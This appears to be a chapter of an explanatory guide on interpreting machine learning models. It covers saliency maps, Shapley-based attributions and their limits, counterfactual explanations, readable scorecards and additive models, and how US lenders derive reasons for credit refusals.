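For images, each pixel is an input, and the attributions for all the pixels form a picture called a saliency map. The simplest type colours each pixel by the slope of the score with respect to it, so the brightest areas are where a small change would affect the score most. SmoothGrad, a variant, averages these slopes over many slightly altered copies of the image to reduce noise. Other methods blur or cover parts of the image and record how much the score changes. LIME divides the image into patches and replaces some of them with the average of the surrounding pixels.

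A bright patch over a tumour may not show that the network found the tumour, because a map can look plausible simply by following the outlines in the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and drew the maps again. Some methods produced very similar maps both times. Such maps can't show what the trained network learned, since the randomised network had learned nothing. The simplest slope-based maps did change, although this alone doesn't make them accurate.

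Radiologists can also test a map by marking where the disease is. *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods with radiologists' outlines. Even the best method located disease less accurately than a human benchmark, and the gap was widest for small abnormalities and those with complex shapes. A poor match may mean that the map misrepresents the network or that the network used some other part of the image. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case a physician shouldn't treat the bright area as the location of the disease.

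### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs, usually the smallest one, that would have led to a different decision. With her delinquency, our applicant's risk is 0.3 + 0.6*u*, which is below 0.5 only if *u* is less than one third. She would have been approved if she had used less than a third of her limit instead of 90%.

This is more useful to her than learning that delinquency had a share of 0.56, since she can't undo a missed payment. It also doesn't require a reference group. But the developer has to decide which changes are possible and how to compare their sizes. Removing the delinquency would also reverse the decision, and no formula can establish whether one missed payment is a bigger change than 57 percentage points of card use.

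When a model has hundreds of inputs, there are many more ways to reverse a decision, and some make no sense in practice. An applicant's credit history can get longer over the next year but not shorter. Other inputs change together. If she lowers her card balance, both her average and her maximum utilisation may fall, and if she takes out a personal loan to do it, a different input gets worse. A counterfactual that changes one number and holds the rest fixed may therefore describe a file that no real person could have.

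### What a share reveals about the model's behaviour

Using her card less would lower our applicant's risk, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that inferring this from a large positive share for utilisation is unsafe in general.

The problem occurs even with a single input. Suppose a model uses only card utilisation and gives a risk of 0.6 to an applicant at 90% and 0.3 to a reference applicant at 20%. Utilisation must get a share of 0.3, the whole difference, because it is the only input. That share would be the same whether risk climbs steadily with utilisation or peaks at 80% and then declines. But raising the applicant's utilisation slightly from 90% would increase their risk in the first case and reduce it in the second.

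The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues extends this to models with many inputs. It covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference from the reference. It is linear if it treats each input on its own when a model adds up separate effects. Shapley values and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorem shows that for any share and any pattern of behaviour near the applicant, some model combines the two. A person who knows only the share therefore can't reliably tell whether raising the input would raise or lower the output. Worst-case sensitivity and specificity add up to no more than 1, which guessing can also achieve.

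The proof assumes a family of models flexible enough to include functions made of straight-line pieces, as neural networks typically are, and a reference outside the range of changes that interests the user. It doesn't apply to linear models, where these methods recover the direction of each effect. It also doesn't show that such failures are common in trained networks. Mathematicians can construct two models with the same share and opposite behaviour, but ordinary training might rarely produce them.

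Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained 10 networks and explained the predictions for 20 examples. To find the true effect of an input, they made 20 copies of each example and varied that input by up to 10% of its full range in either direction. They then checked whether the attributions could predict if raising the input would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all.

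SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain slopes, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, which makes sense because they measure the model's behaviour near the example. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. The networks were small, and the credit network was right only about 80% of the time, so the results may not carry over exactly to a bank's model. But they show that the theorem applies beyond contrived examples.

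A developer with access to the model can avoid the problem by changing an input and running the model again. For example, she can lower an applicant's card use to see whether that would help. More complicated questions need more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for 10 inputs and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in an input moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. That many runs take little compute for a small credit model, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs the developer wants to vary together.

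### Tests on real credit files

Blattner and colleagues at FinRegLab and Stanford tested explanation tools on a task closer to a lender's own. They trained several models on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017, including a logistic regression, boosted trees and a large neural network with hundreds of inputs. They selected 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted risk of default exceeded 10% and asked for the four inputs that had contributed most to each refusal. Five companies supplied answers, and the researchers added answers from four open-source tools.

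No one knew the correct reasons, so the researchers tested the answers indirectly. For each refused applicant, they found the person in the data who was most similar on the four named inputs and checked whether the model would approve that person. If the model often approved the similar person, something other than those four inputs must have mattered.

| How the tool chose the four inputs | Similar people approved, complex models | Similar people approved, logistic regression |
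|---|---|---|
| Largest positive Shapley values | 4% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% |
| At random | 33% | 27% |

On the complex models, the best Shapley tools were far better than a random choice, and LIME was only slightly better. Two other tools ranked Shapley values by size alone, ignoring whether they were positive or negative, and with the worse of the two, 24% of similar people were approved. Such a tool may list something that helped an applicant, such as her long credit history, as a reason for refusing her. A lender therefore learns little from a vendor's statement that its product "uses SHAP".

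In a second test, the researchers changed the four inputs in the applicant's favour. Changing those chosen by the best Shapley tools lowered the predicted risk of default by an average of four percentage points on the complex models and brought 13% of the applicants below the cut-off. Changing four random inputs brought only 2% below it. Changing the inputs chosen by LIME raised the predicted risk by one point on average. LIME did much better on the logistic regression, possibly because a linear formula is a better substitute for a model that is nearly linear.

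These results are more encouraging than those of Bilodeau and colleagues, but don't contradict them. In the credit tests, the best tools picked out inputs that mattered on average across thousands of refusals, but the tests don't show that the size of an input's share predicts what a small change in that input will do for a particular person. Most applicants remained below the standard for approval even when all four inputs improved, because models with hundreds of inputs give little weight to each one.

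The tools often disagreed. On the complex models, two tools that used the largest positive Shapley values agreed on an average of 1.8 of the four inputs, and two LIME tools agreed on 0.3. Many of the disagreements were minor. For example, one tool might list payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late. When the researchers grouped inputs by type, agreement between the Shapley tools rose to about 2.3 out of four. On the logistic regression, the same tools agreed on 2.4 inputs before grouping and 2.7 after.

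Explanation methods disagree outside credit too. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and found that they often got conflicting explanations from different methods and had no principled way to choose between them. Better software can remove some of these conflicts, but others are unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose two inputs carry almost the same information, and two equally accurate models each rely on a different one. A ranking of the two inputs must change when the lender replaces one model with the other, or it will be wrong about at least one model. The remaining option is to leave the inputs unranked, for instance by reporting them as a group.

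Based on the credit tests, FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) similarly recommends grouping related inputs carefully, and it adds that no tool was best for every regulatory purpose. By April 2026, FinRegLab was describing some of the common techniques as well accepted among lenders, although research on new ones continued.

Blattner and colleagues also asked companies to find realistic changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. These are called counterfactual explanations. The companies knew which inputs could change in that time and how much they typically changed. Some searched by trial and error, starting with the inputs that had the largest Shapley values. One looked for a group of approved applicants whose files seemed easiest for the refused applicant to match, and others used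 automated searches for the smallest set of changes.

| Model | Average number of changes proposed | Applicants approved after the changes | Changes larger than any seen in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| Boosted trees | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The averages for the complex models hide large differences between tools. The most successful tool on the large network got 73% of applicants approved, but it proposed an average of 538 changes for each, far too many for anyone to follow. Tools that proposed only four changes usually failed to reverse the decision. The task was also hard because the researchers included many applicants who were far from the cut-off. Short, realistic advice may be easier to find for people who only just missed it, but the study didn't report their results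 separately.

The proposed changes often had little to do with the reasons for refusal. On the complex models, more than a third of applicants got a list of changes that included none of the four inputs the same company had named as the main reasons. When two companies proposed changes for the same applicant, their lists had nothing in common more than 80% of the time.

### Why an attribution doesn't identify causes

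An attribution describes one model's calculation. Once the developer has fixed the reference and the rule for dividing the difference, another person with the same model can repeat the calculation and get the same result, apart from small differences due to sampling. The attribution is just as valid when the model is wrong. For example, our applicant's delinquency has a share of 0.56 against the first reference even if the lender recorded it by mistake.

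An accurate attribution also doesn't establish that the input affects the outcome the model predicts. Bilodeau and colleagues mention the possibility that a network uses a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease. Suppose the mark comes from a portable scanner that staff use for patients too ill to leave their beds. The network could learn that the mark is associated with serious illness, and an accurate attribution would give the mark a large share. Erasing the mark would lower the patient's score but wouldn't make him healthier. The attribution would still help a developer see that the network may fail at a hospital with different scanners.

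The same caution applies to financial advice. In the small credit network, higher card use lowers the predicted risk of an applicant with no delinquency, perhaps because past borrowers who used their cards heavily and always paid had steadier incomes. But an applicant who runs up her balance to improve her score doesn't gain a steadier income, and the extra debt may make her more likely to default. Blattner and colleagues likewise say of their own results that the effect of a change in behaviour depends on causal relationships between inputs, which can't be learned from the data alone. To find out whether lower card balances prevent defaults, a lender would need other evidence, such as a trial in which some randomly chosen borrowers get help paying down their cards.

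## Models built to be readable

Developers can avoid computed explanations by building readable models, whose structure shows how each input affects the output. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they should do this whenever a decision can seriously affect someone's life. She points out that if an explanation matched the model in every case, the lender could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that sometimes differs from the model misleads some applicants, who cannot tell that theirs is wrong.

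A readable model also helps people combine a score with what they already know. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending. It ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not realise this. A loan officer who hears that an applicant has just started a better job has a similar problem if she can't tell whether the score already reflects it. Mistakes are easier to catch in a short list of inputs. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

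Rudin thinks readable models are usually as accurate as other models, or nearly so, when the inputs are already meaningful quantities, such as a patient's age. She reasons that if many different models fit the data about equally well, which is called model multiplicity, at least one of them is probably readable. This is a conjecture, and finding that model may take a lot of computing and expert time. Several readable models may also fit equally well but give different results for the same applicant. Reading one of them shows which factors it uses, but not whether they are the right ones.

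She suggests that governments bar companies from using an unreadable model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker rule would make companies report how well readable methods perform on the same task.

### Scorecards and additive models

A scorecard gives points for a few facts about a person and converts the total into a probability. An invented one for credit might look like this:

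| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Recent delinquency | 2 |
| Uses more than 75% of card limit | 1 |
| Opened an account in the past six months | 1 |
| Oldest account is over ten years old | −1 |

Suppose a total of 1 means a 12% risk of default, 2 means 27%, 3 means 50% and 4 means 73%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7. An applicant with a recent delinquency who uses 90% of her credit limit has 3 points if the other two facts don't apply. She can work out for herself that using less than 75% would bring her risk down to 27%.

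Experts have written scorecards by hand for about a century, but Rudin describes a program, RiskSLIM, that chooses the facts and points from data. It looks for the card that minimises

average prediction error + *λ* × number of facts that earn points

where the points must be whole numbers from −10 to 10. The developer sets *λ* according to how much accuracy she would give up to make the card one line shorter. Rounding the weights of an ordinary regression is easier but tends to produce less accurate cards.

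The invented card treats an applicant at 76% of her limit the same as one at 100%. A generalised additive model avoids this by giving each input a curve instead of a fixed number of points:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *fₙ*(*xₙ*)

Logistic regression is a generalized additive model in which the curve for each input is a straight line. The explainable boosting machine, a popular model of the same type, builds each input's curve from many small decision trees that use only that input. The developer can plot the sum of those trees as a single curve, however many there are.

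Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained such a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. These are some of the points on its curve for age:

| Age | Contribution to log odds | Odds of death multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 18–50 | −0.27 | 0.76 |
| 70 | 0 | 1 |
| 82 | +0.20 | 1.22 |
| 86 | +0.35 | 1.42 |

The curve is flat up to age 50, rises slowly until the mid-60s and then climbs quickly. It jumps slightly at 67, which Caruana and colleagues suggest may reflect changes in activity or health insurance after retirement. The software shifts each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. A patient's contributions therefore still depend on a reference group, but it is the same for everyone, and the contributions add up exactly to the prediction.

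A plain additive model can't represent an input whose effect depends on another input, such as card use in the small credit network, which raises the risk only for applicants with a delinquency. Developers can add terms for selected pairs of inputs, *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*), and plot each one as a coloured grid. Caruana and colleagues' program first fitted the single curves, then searched for the pairs that would most reduce the remaining errors. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

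### Monotonic constraints

A developer can also make a complicated model partly readable by requiring the output to move in only one direction as an input rises. In a tree-based credit model, for example, the training program rejects any split that would assign a lower risk to people with more missed payments, and it prevents later splits from reversing that order. In a neural network, the developer can restrict the signs of the weights that connect the input to the output.

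The small credit network would break a rule that higher card use must never lower the risk. Its second unit, *h*₂, rises with card use, and the network multiplies it by −0.2. If the developer set this weight to zero, everyone without a delinquency would get a risk of 0.30 regardless of card use. Our applicant, who has a delinquency, would still get 0.84.

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the share of a prediction attributed to an input doesn't reliably indicate whether raising that input would raise the risk. A monotonic constraint guarantees the direction of the effect for every applicant, though not its size. A sum of a thousand monotonic trees is otherwise as hard to read as a sum of a thousand unconstrained ones.

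Requiring a relationship to be monotonic reduces a model's accuracy if the true relationship changes direction. FinRegLab gives the example of people with average card use, who may be safer than both those who almost never use credit and those close to their limits. Some lenders therefore require most relationships to be monotonic but allow exceptions for strong patterns that make intuitive sense.

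### The pneumonia model and asthma

The best-known case for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project that Caruana and colleagues describe. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

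The researchers also tried a less accurate program that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the records, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. But a hospital that used the rule to decide on admission might have sent people with asthma home without the care that had kept earlier patients alive.

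The researchers couldn't read this rule in the neural networks, but they assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern from the same data. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they were more worried about patterns they hadn't found. If hospitals also treated pregnant women more aggressively, for example, a network might rate them as low risk too. The researchers therefore rejected the neural networks and used only readable models such as logistic regression. The regression had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

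About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. It showed the same asthma effect, as well as lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because they too had received earlier or more intensive care. An expert can delete or redraw the curve for any of these factors without affecting the rest of the model. The heart rate curve also revealed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

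Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the model with the unrepaired asthma curve is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An accuracy test can't reveal this problem, because the asthma patients in the test data received the same special care. Repairing the model would probably lower its measured accuracy. Somebody with medical knowledge has to notice that a pattern makes no sense, and few such patterns will be as obvious as the one for asthma.

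### The cost in accuracy

In the 2015 comparison, the additive models matched or beat methods that are much harder to read:

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (average of many trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

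In 2018, FICO released data on applications for home equity credit lines and set researchers a public challenge to predict repayment and explain the predictions. According to Rudin, FICO told entrants to build an unreadable model and explain it afterwards. She and her colleagues instead submitted an additive model, which they describe in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). It won a prize, and Rudin reports that readable models performed as well as unreadable ones.

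An IBM team submitted just two rules with three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that they were 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model. The entry ranked first when data scientists were shown the explanations and had to predict the model's output. But *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), a later paper on the additive model, argues that such rules are unlikely to rank applicants well by risk, which lenders need to do to set interest rates. The additive model had an AUC of around 0.80.

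The challenge favoured readable models because each of its 23 inputs already had a clear meaning. The 2018 paper itself says that most algorithms perform almost equally well on this kind of data.

More recent comparisons are less conclusive. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as default. A developer who wants a readable credit model may therefore have to try several kinds. Billa and colleagues also cite an earlier study of additive models that found strong evidence against a trade-off between readability and accuracy. By contrast, *XNNTab* (2025) reports that a new neural network beat standard readable models on nearly all of its test datasets. However,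 the network's developers ran that comparison themselves, and they present their network as readable too.

The strongest new competitors are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that developers train in advance, mostly on huge numbers of artificial tables. The lender gives the network a table of past borrowers and their outcomes, along with the new applicants, and the network predicts which applicants will default. It needs no further training to do this. The lender has no fitted formula to inspect, because each prediction depends on the network's existing weights and on all the past borrowers in the table.

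Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. The best was a foundation model, TabPFN-3, with an average AUC of 0.764, followed at some distance by the best boosted trees (CatBoost), with 0.750. In further tests, they reduced the number of borrowers or the share who defaulted:

| Method | 750 borrowers | 15% default | 0.25% default |
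|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.700 | 0.783 | 0.718 |
| Boosted trees | 0.677 | 0.770 | 0.683 |
| Logistic regression | 0.673 | 0.716 | 0.689 |

Logistic regression scored almost as well as boosted trees when the data covered few borrowers, and slightly better when defaults were very rare. But with plenty of data and a 15% default rate, it scored 0.054 lower. That is a large gap in lending, about six times the relative gain Nubank got from its transformer.

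Baesens and colleagues didn't test any additive models, so their results don't show how much of the gap a more accurate readable model would close. In the 2015 medical data, additive models closed all or nearly all of the corresponding gap. The foundation model underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by only 0.1. Lenders can correct for this by recalibrating the predictions.

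Some researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an earlier system, GAMformer, in which a foundation model produces the curves of an additive model in a single step. A lender could then read the curves, though not the network that produced them.

### Images and free text

Readable models are much weaker when the inputs have no meaning of their own. A radiologist would learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of one pixel, and the same pixel shows different tissue in different scans. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved accuracy on images and that interpretability is much harder to define for them.

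A concept bottleneck model splits the task in two. A neural network first scores a lung scan for features that a radiologist would recognise, such as whether a spot has spiky edges. A simple model then estimates the risk of cancer from those scores alone. If the radiologist sees that the edges are smooth, she can correct the score and get a new estimate.

Training such a model usually requires specialists to label these features in many images. The final risk estimate also can't reflect useful signs left off the list, unless the scores carry hidden information about those signs, in which case the scores no longer match their labels. The first step is still an ordinary neural network, so the radiologist can see that it reported spiky edges but not why.

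Prototype networks compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. Rudin describes one that identifies birds by finding similarities, such as a head that resembles a clay-colored sparrow's in a training image, and adding up their weighted scores. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. The comparisons are part of the calculation, not an explanation constructed afterward. But training also determines what the network counts as similar, and a person may not be able to tell what two matched patches have in common.

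A developer can turn a doctor's free-text notes into named inputs, such as a diagnosis or a drug, and put those into an additive model. This loses any information the inputs leave out. An additive model also can't replace a language model that drafts a treatment recommendation, because it produces a number rather than text.

### Whether people understand readable models

A model can be readable in principle but too long for anyone to read. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model had 56 terms, but their model for hospital readmission had 4,456. They showed only the six largest terms for each patient and acknowledged that these don't fully explain a prediction. Rudin herself cites research suggesting that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

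Overlapping inputs make even a short list of terms misleading. For one readmission patient, four of the top six terms counted previous hospital stays, in total and in the past 12, six and three months. Each had a moderate effect, adding at most 0.31 to the log odds, but together they added 1.11, which triples the odds of readmission. A clinician who looked at them one by one could easily underestimate how much the patient's history mattered.

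Seeing how a model works may also make people worse at catching its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) by asking online participants to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its good predictions more closely. They were also less likely to notice and correct its large errors, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. The participants weren't underwriters or clinicians, so experts might do better. But researchers found the asthma rule while examining a model before anyone used it on patients, and a clinician with a few minutes for each case may not have the same opportunity.

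### SCHUFA's new credit score

SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose earlier scoring led to a ruling by the EU's highest court. In March 2026 it introduced a simplified score from 100 to 999 points. The trade association BIIA reports that the score uses 12 of 250 possible criteria. According to Expatica, a guide for people living abroad, these include payment defaults, the age of a person's oldest bank account or credit card, and how long they have lived at their current address. Having no payment defaults can earn up to 264 points.

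A simple formula is of little use to applicants if the company keeps it secret. According to Rudin, COMPAS might be readable if its owner published it. SCHUFA has disclosed its criteria, and *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that consumers can calculate their own scores.

However, the lender may be using a different score. SCHUFA says that only about 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores have switched to the new one, and it expects about 50% to have done so by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval before they switch. A person can therefore work out her new score exactly and still be refused because of an older one.

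The change also caused confusion. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, analysed cases that people brought to its advice centres between March and May 2026. Some reported that their scores had fallen sharply during the switch even though they saw no change in their own behaviour. These cases don't show how common the problem was, since people whose scores rose had little reason to seek advice. They do point to a limit of publishing the formula. People can use it to check their new score, but they can't work out why it differs from the old one unless they also know how SCHUFA calculated the old score.

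## Giving a refused credit applicant the reasons

A US lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant why, or tell her how to find out. Two federal laws create this duty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers the lender's decision, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers the information the lender got from a credit bureau. Neither law prescribes a method for calculating the reasons, so lenders have had to work out their own for machine learning models.

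### What US law requires

ECOA applies when a lender refuses credit on the terms requested, closes an account, worsens its terms or denies a request for a higher limit. The lender must state its specific principal reasons, which must accurately describe factors it considered or scored. Saying only that the applicant fell short of internal standards or that her score was too low isn't enough. If the lender automatically rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy, the notice must list the bankruptcy, whatever the model calculated. The law doesn't set a number of reasons, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, says in its official interpretation that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

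The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor mattered. In our small credit network example, the lender could list "recent delinquency" and "high card use" in its notice to the applicant without mentioning that her card use counts against her only because of the delinquency.

FCRA adds duties when the lender relied on a credit report. The notice must identify the credit bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute mistakes in it. If the lender used a credit score, the notice must also give the score, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered it (Federal Register, 2011). The lender can add a fifth if one of the factors is the number of recent credit inquiries.

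An applicant may therefore receive two lists that don't match. Her credit score might be low mainly because her accounts are new, while the lender, using its own model, refused her mainly because of a missed payment. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the rules that implement ECOA, the key factors behind a credit score don't count as the reasons for the lender's decision.

### The CFPB circulars and their withdrawal

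According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the CFPB said in Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022, that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. On this reading, a lender can't excuse a vague letter by saying that its neural network is too complex to explain.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) states that lenders may use the checklist of common reasons on the agency's sample forms only if it contains the real reason, not just the closest one. If an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, telling her that she had "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender believed that profession mattered because it predicts income. A lender that cut a customer's card limit because of where she shops would likewise need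 to write more than "purchasing history", and might have to name the type of shop or the goods. The circular cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited customers' credit partly because they shopped at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

A US lender using a model like Nubank's would struggle to meet this standard, because it would have to trace the score back through unlabelled numbers to particular kinds of transaction.

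The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), and its web page for Circular 2023-03 now contains only a note that the content has been archived. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives general grounds for withdrawing 67 documents at once. The agency wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It is also cutting back its enforcement, and it argues that companies had little reason to rely on documents that were never binding. It adds that the withdrawal isn't necessarily final.

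The notice claims that much of the agency's past guidance was inconsistent with the law, but it doesn't say that either of these circulars was. Its detailed example concerns fees for account information. The National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), says that the notice doesn't question the content of any of the documents, which seems too generous given the notice's general claim about past guidance.

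Withdrawing the circulars did not change ECOA or Regulation B. The circulars were policy statements that created no duties, and the rules against giving inaccurate reasons and against ticking the closest listed reason come from Regulation B and its commentary. FinRegLab still described both rules as current requirements in April 2026. The 2026 amendments to Regulation B concern other matters, chiefly discrimination, according to Goodwin Procter's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026).

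Lenders now run less risk of getting caught. The CFPB says it is reducing enforcement to the areas where statutes require it and won't prioritise cases against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can still act. But if a lender tells the applicant with the unwelcome profession that her income is too low, these regulators will have to argue from the general wording of the regulation, without an official document that covers her case.

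### From attributions to a list of reasons

FinRegLab's 2026 framework sets out how a lender can produce notices from a machine learning model. The lender chooses an attribution method and a reference group, calculates each input's share, combines related inputs, ranks the results, puts them into words and tests them.

To identify the reasons for a refusal, many lenders with boosted-tree models use a version of SHAP designed for decision trees, while those with neural networks tend to use integrated gradients. Some lenders have begun to use Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that accounts for groups of related inputs.

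Some lenders used to train a second, linear model to imitate the machine learning model, then read the reasons from the second model's weights. FinRegLab says lenders should not use these proxy models for notices, because such models can't accurately measure how much each input mattered in the original. For example, a linear imitation of the small credit network might give card use a positive weight for everybody and so count heavy use against people it actually helped.

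The choice of reference group can change the leading reason, as it did for our applicant. By default, SHAP software often compares the applicant with a random sample of people from the development data. Many lenders use approved applicants instead, because the notice has to explain a refusal, while others use everyone who applied. Some lenders measure how far each factor pulled the applicant's score below the highest the model can give. This benchmark has the advantage of staying the same when the lender changes its cut-off.

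Once the lender has the shares, it has to decide which inputs belong together. FinRegLab illustrates this with a refused applicant who has these eight largest shares:

| Input | Applicant's value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Bank card delinquencies, last 30 days | 2 | 0.20 |
| Retail card delinquencies, last 30 days | 1 | 0.20 |
| Bank card delinquencies, last 90 days | 6 | 0.15 |
| Retail card delinquencies, last 90 days | 3 | 0.15 |
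| Card utilisation today | 101% | 0.10 |
| Total unsecured debt | $124,058 | 0.10 |
| Bankruptcies, last five years | 1 | 0.10 |
| Average card utilisation, last six months | 99% | 0.10 |

If the lender listed the four largest shares, every reason would be about late card payments, and the applicant wouldn't learn that anything else had counted against her. But Shapley values still make sense when added together, so the lender can total the shares of related inputs:

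| Reason | Total share |
|---|---|
| Too many recent delinquencies on credit card accounts | 0.70 |
| Credit utilisation too high | 0.20 |
| Unsecured balances too high | 0.10 |
| Recent bankruptcies | 0.10 |

The notice now covers four separate problems, but even with the same model and applicant, the lender's choice of groups partly determines which ones appear. If the lender had treated bank cards and retail cards separately, each would have totalled 0.35, and utilisation would have come third. Unsecured balances and the bankruptcy would then have tied for the last place on a four-item list, so the lender would have had to drop one or add a fifth reason.

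FinRegLab recommends grouping inputs by starting with those that developers derived from the same quantity, such as the average, highest and lowest card balance. Some lenders also look for inputs that rise and fall together, but correlation alone doesn't justify a group. Each input should almost always belong to only one reason, and the reason's label has to describe what the model is using. A broad label such as "credit history" could cover most of a credit file and hide the cause of the refusal.

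Grouping inputs can also hide where a mistake might be. A lender may take an applicant's debts from a credit bureau and her income from tax records or bank statements. If the notice gives only "debt-to-income ratio" as a reason, she doesn't know which of these records to check. Some lenders therefore keep the two inputs separate in the model, and others state whether high debt or low income was the main cause.

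### When "utilisation too high" is false

A Shapley value shows that an input raised the applicant's predicted risk compared with the reference group, but not whether the input was too high or too low. Lenders have to check this separately before they give "too high" as a reason.

Credit utilisation is a good example, because FinRegLab reports that models often predict the lowest risk in the middle of the range. Suppose that, with everything else equal, a model predicts a risk of 8% for people who use none of their credit limit, 5% for those who use 30% and 12% for those who use 95%. If the lender compares applicants with a person at 30%, utilisation will get a positive share at both 0% and 95%. If the software then attaches the phrase "credit utilisation too high" to every positive share, the person who never uses her card will get a false reason. She can't use it any less, and she won't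 learn that using it a little might have helped.

To catch such cases, a developer can draw a partial dependence plot, which shows how the model's average prediction changes as one input rises. The average can still hide opposite effects. If half the applicants scored by the small credit network had a delinquency, the plot for utilisation would slope upwards, even though higher utilisation lowers the risk for all applicants without one. An individual conditional expectation plot shows both effects because it draws a separate line for each applicant.

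If the relationship between a factor and the credit score changes direction, the lender can write separate reasons for low and high values, provided its software reliably gives each applicant the right one. It can also force the relationship to be monotonic, which makes the wording simpler but may make the model less accurate. Or it can leave the direction out, because the law doesn't require one. A reason such as "number of credit lines" is then true for every applicant, but they can't tell from it whether to open an account or close one.

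### Testing the reasons

A lender can test one of the reasons in a refused applicant's notice by replacing all the inputs behind it with those of a randomly chosen good applicant and running the model again. The predicted risk should fall, and the reason should drop down the list of reasons. The lender repeats this with several good applicants and averages the change in the score.

In FinRegLab's example, the developer replaces the four delinquency counts with zeros. The delinquency reason disappears, predicted risk falls, and the shares of the remaining reasons rise slightly, to 0.23 for utilisation, 0.12 for unsecured balances and 0.11 for the bankruptcy. These shares would not have changed in a model that simply adds up separate effects, so the rise shows that the delinquencies interacted with the other inputs.

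Replacing the whole group at once matters because its inputs overlap. If the developer had removed only the late payments from the past 30 days, the counts for the past 90 days would still have included them, and the model would have scored a file that couldn't exist. Taking the new values from a real person also keeps the inputs within the group consistent with one another, though not necessarily with the rest of the file.

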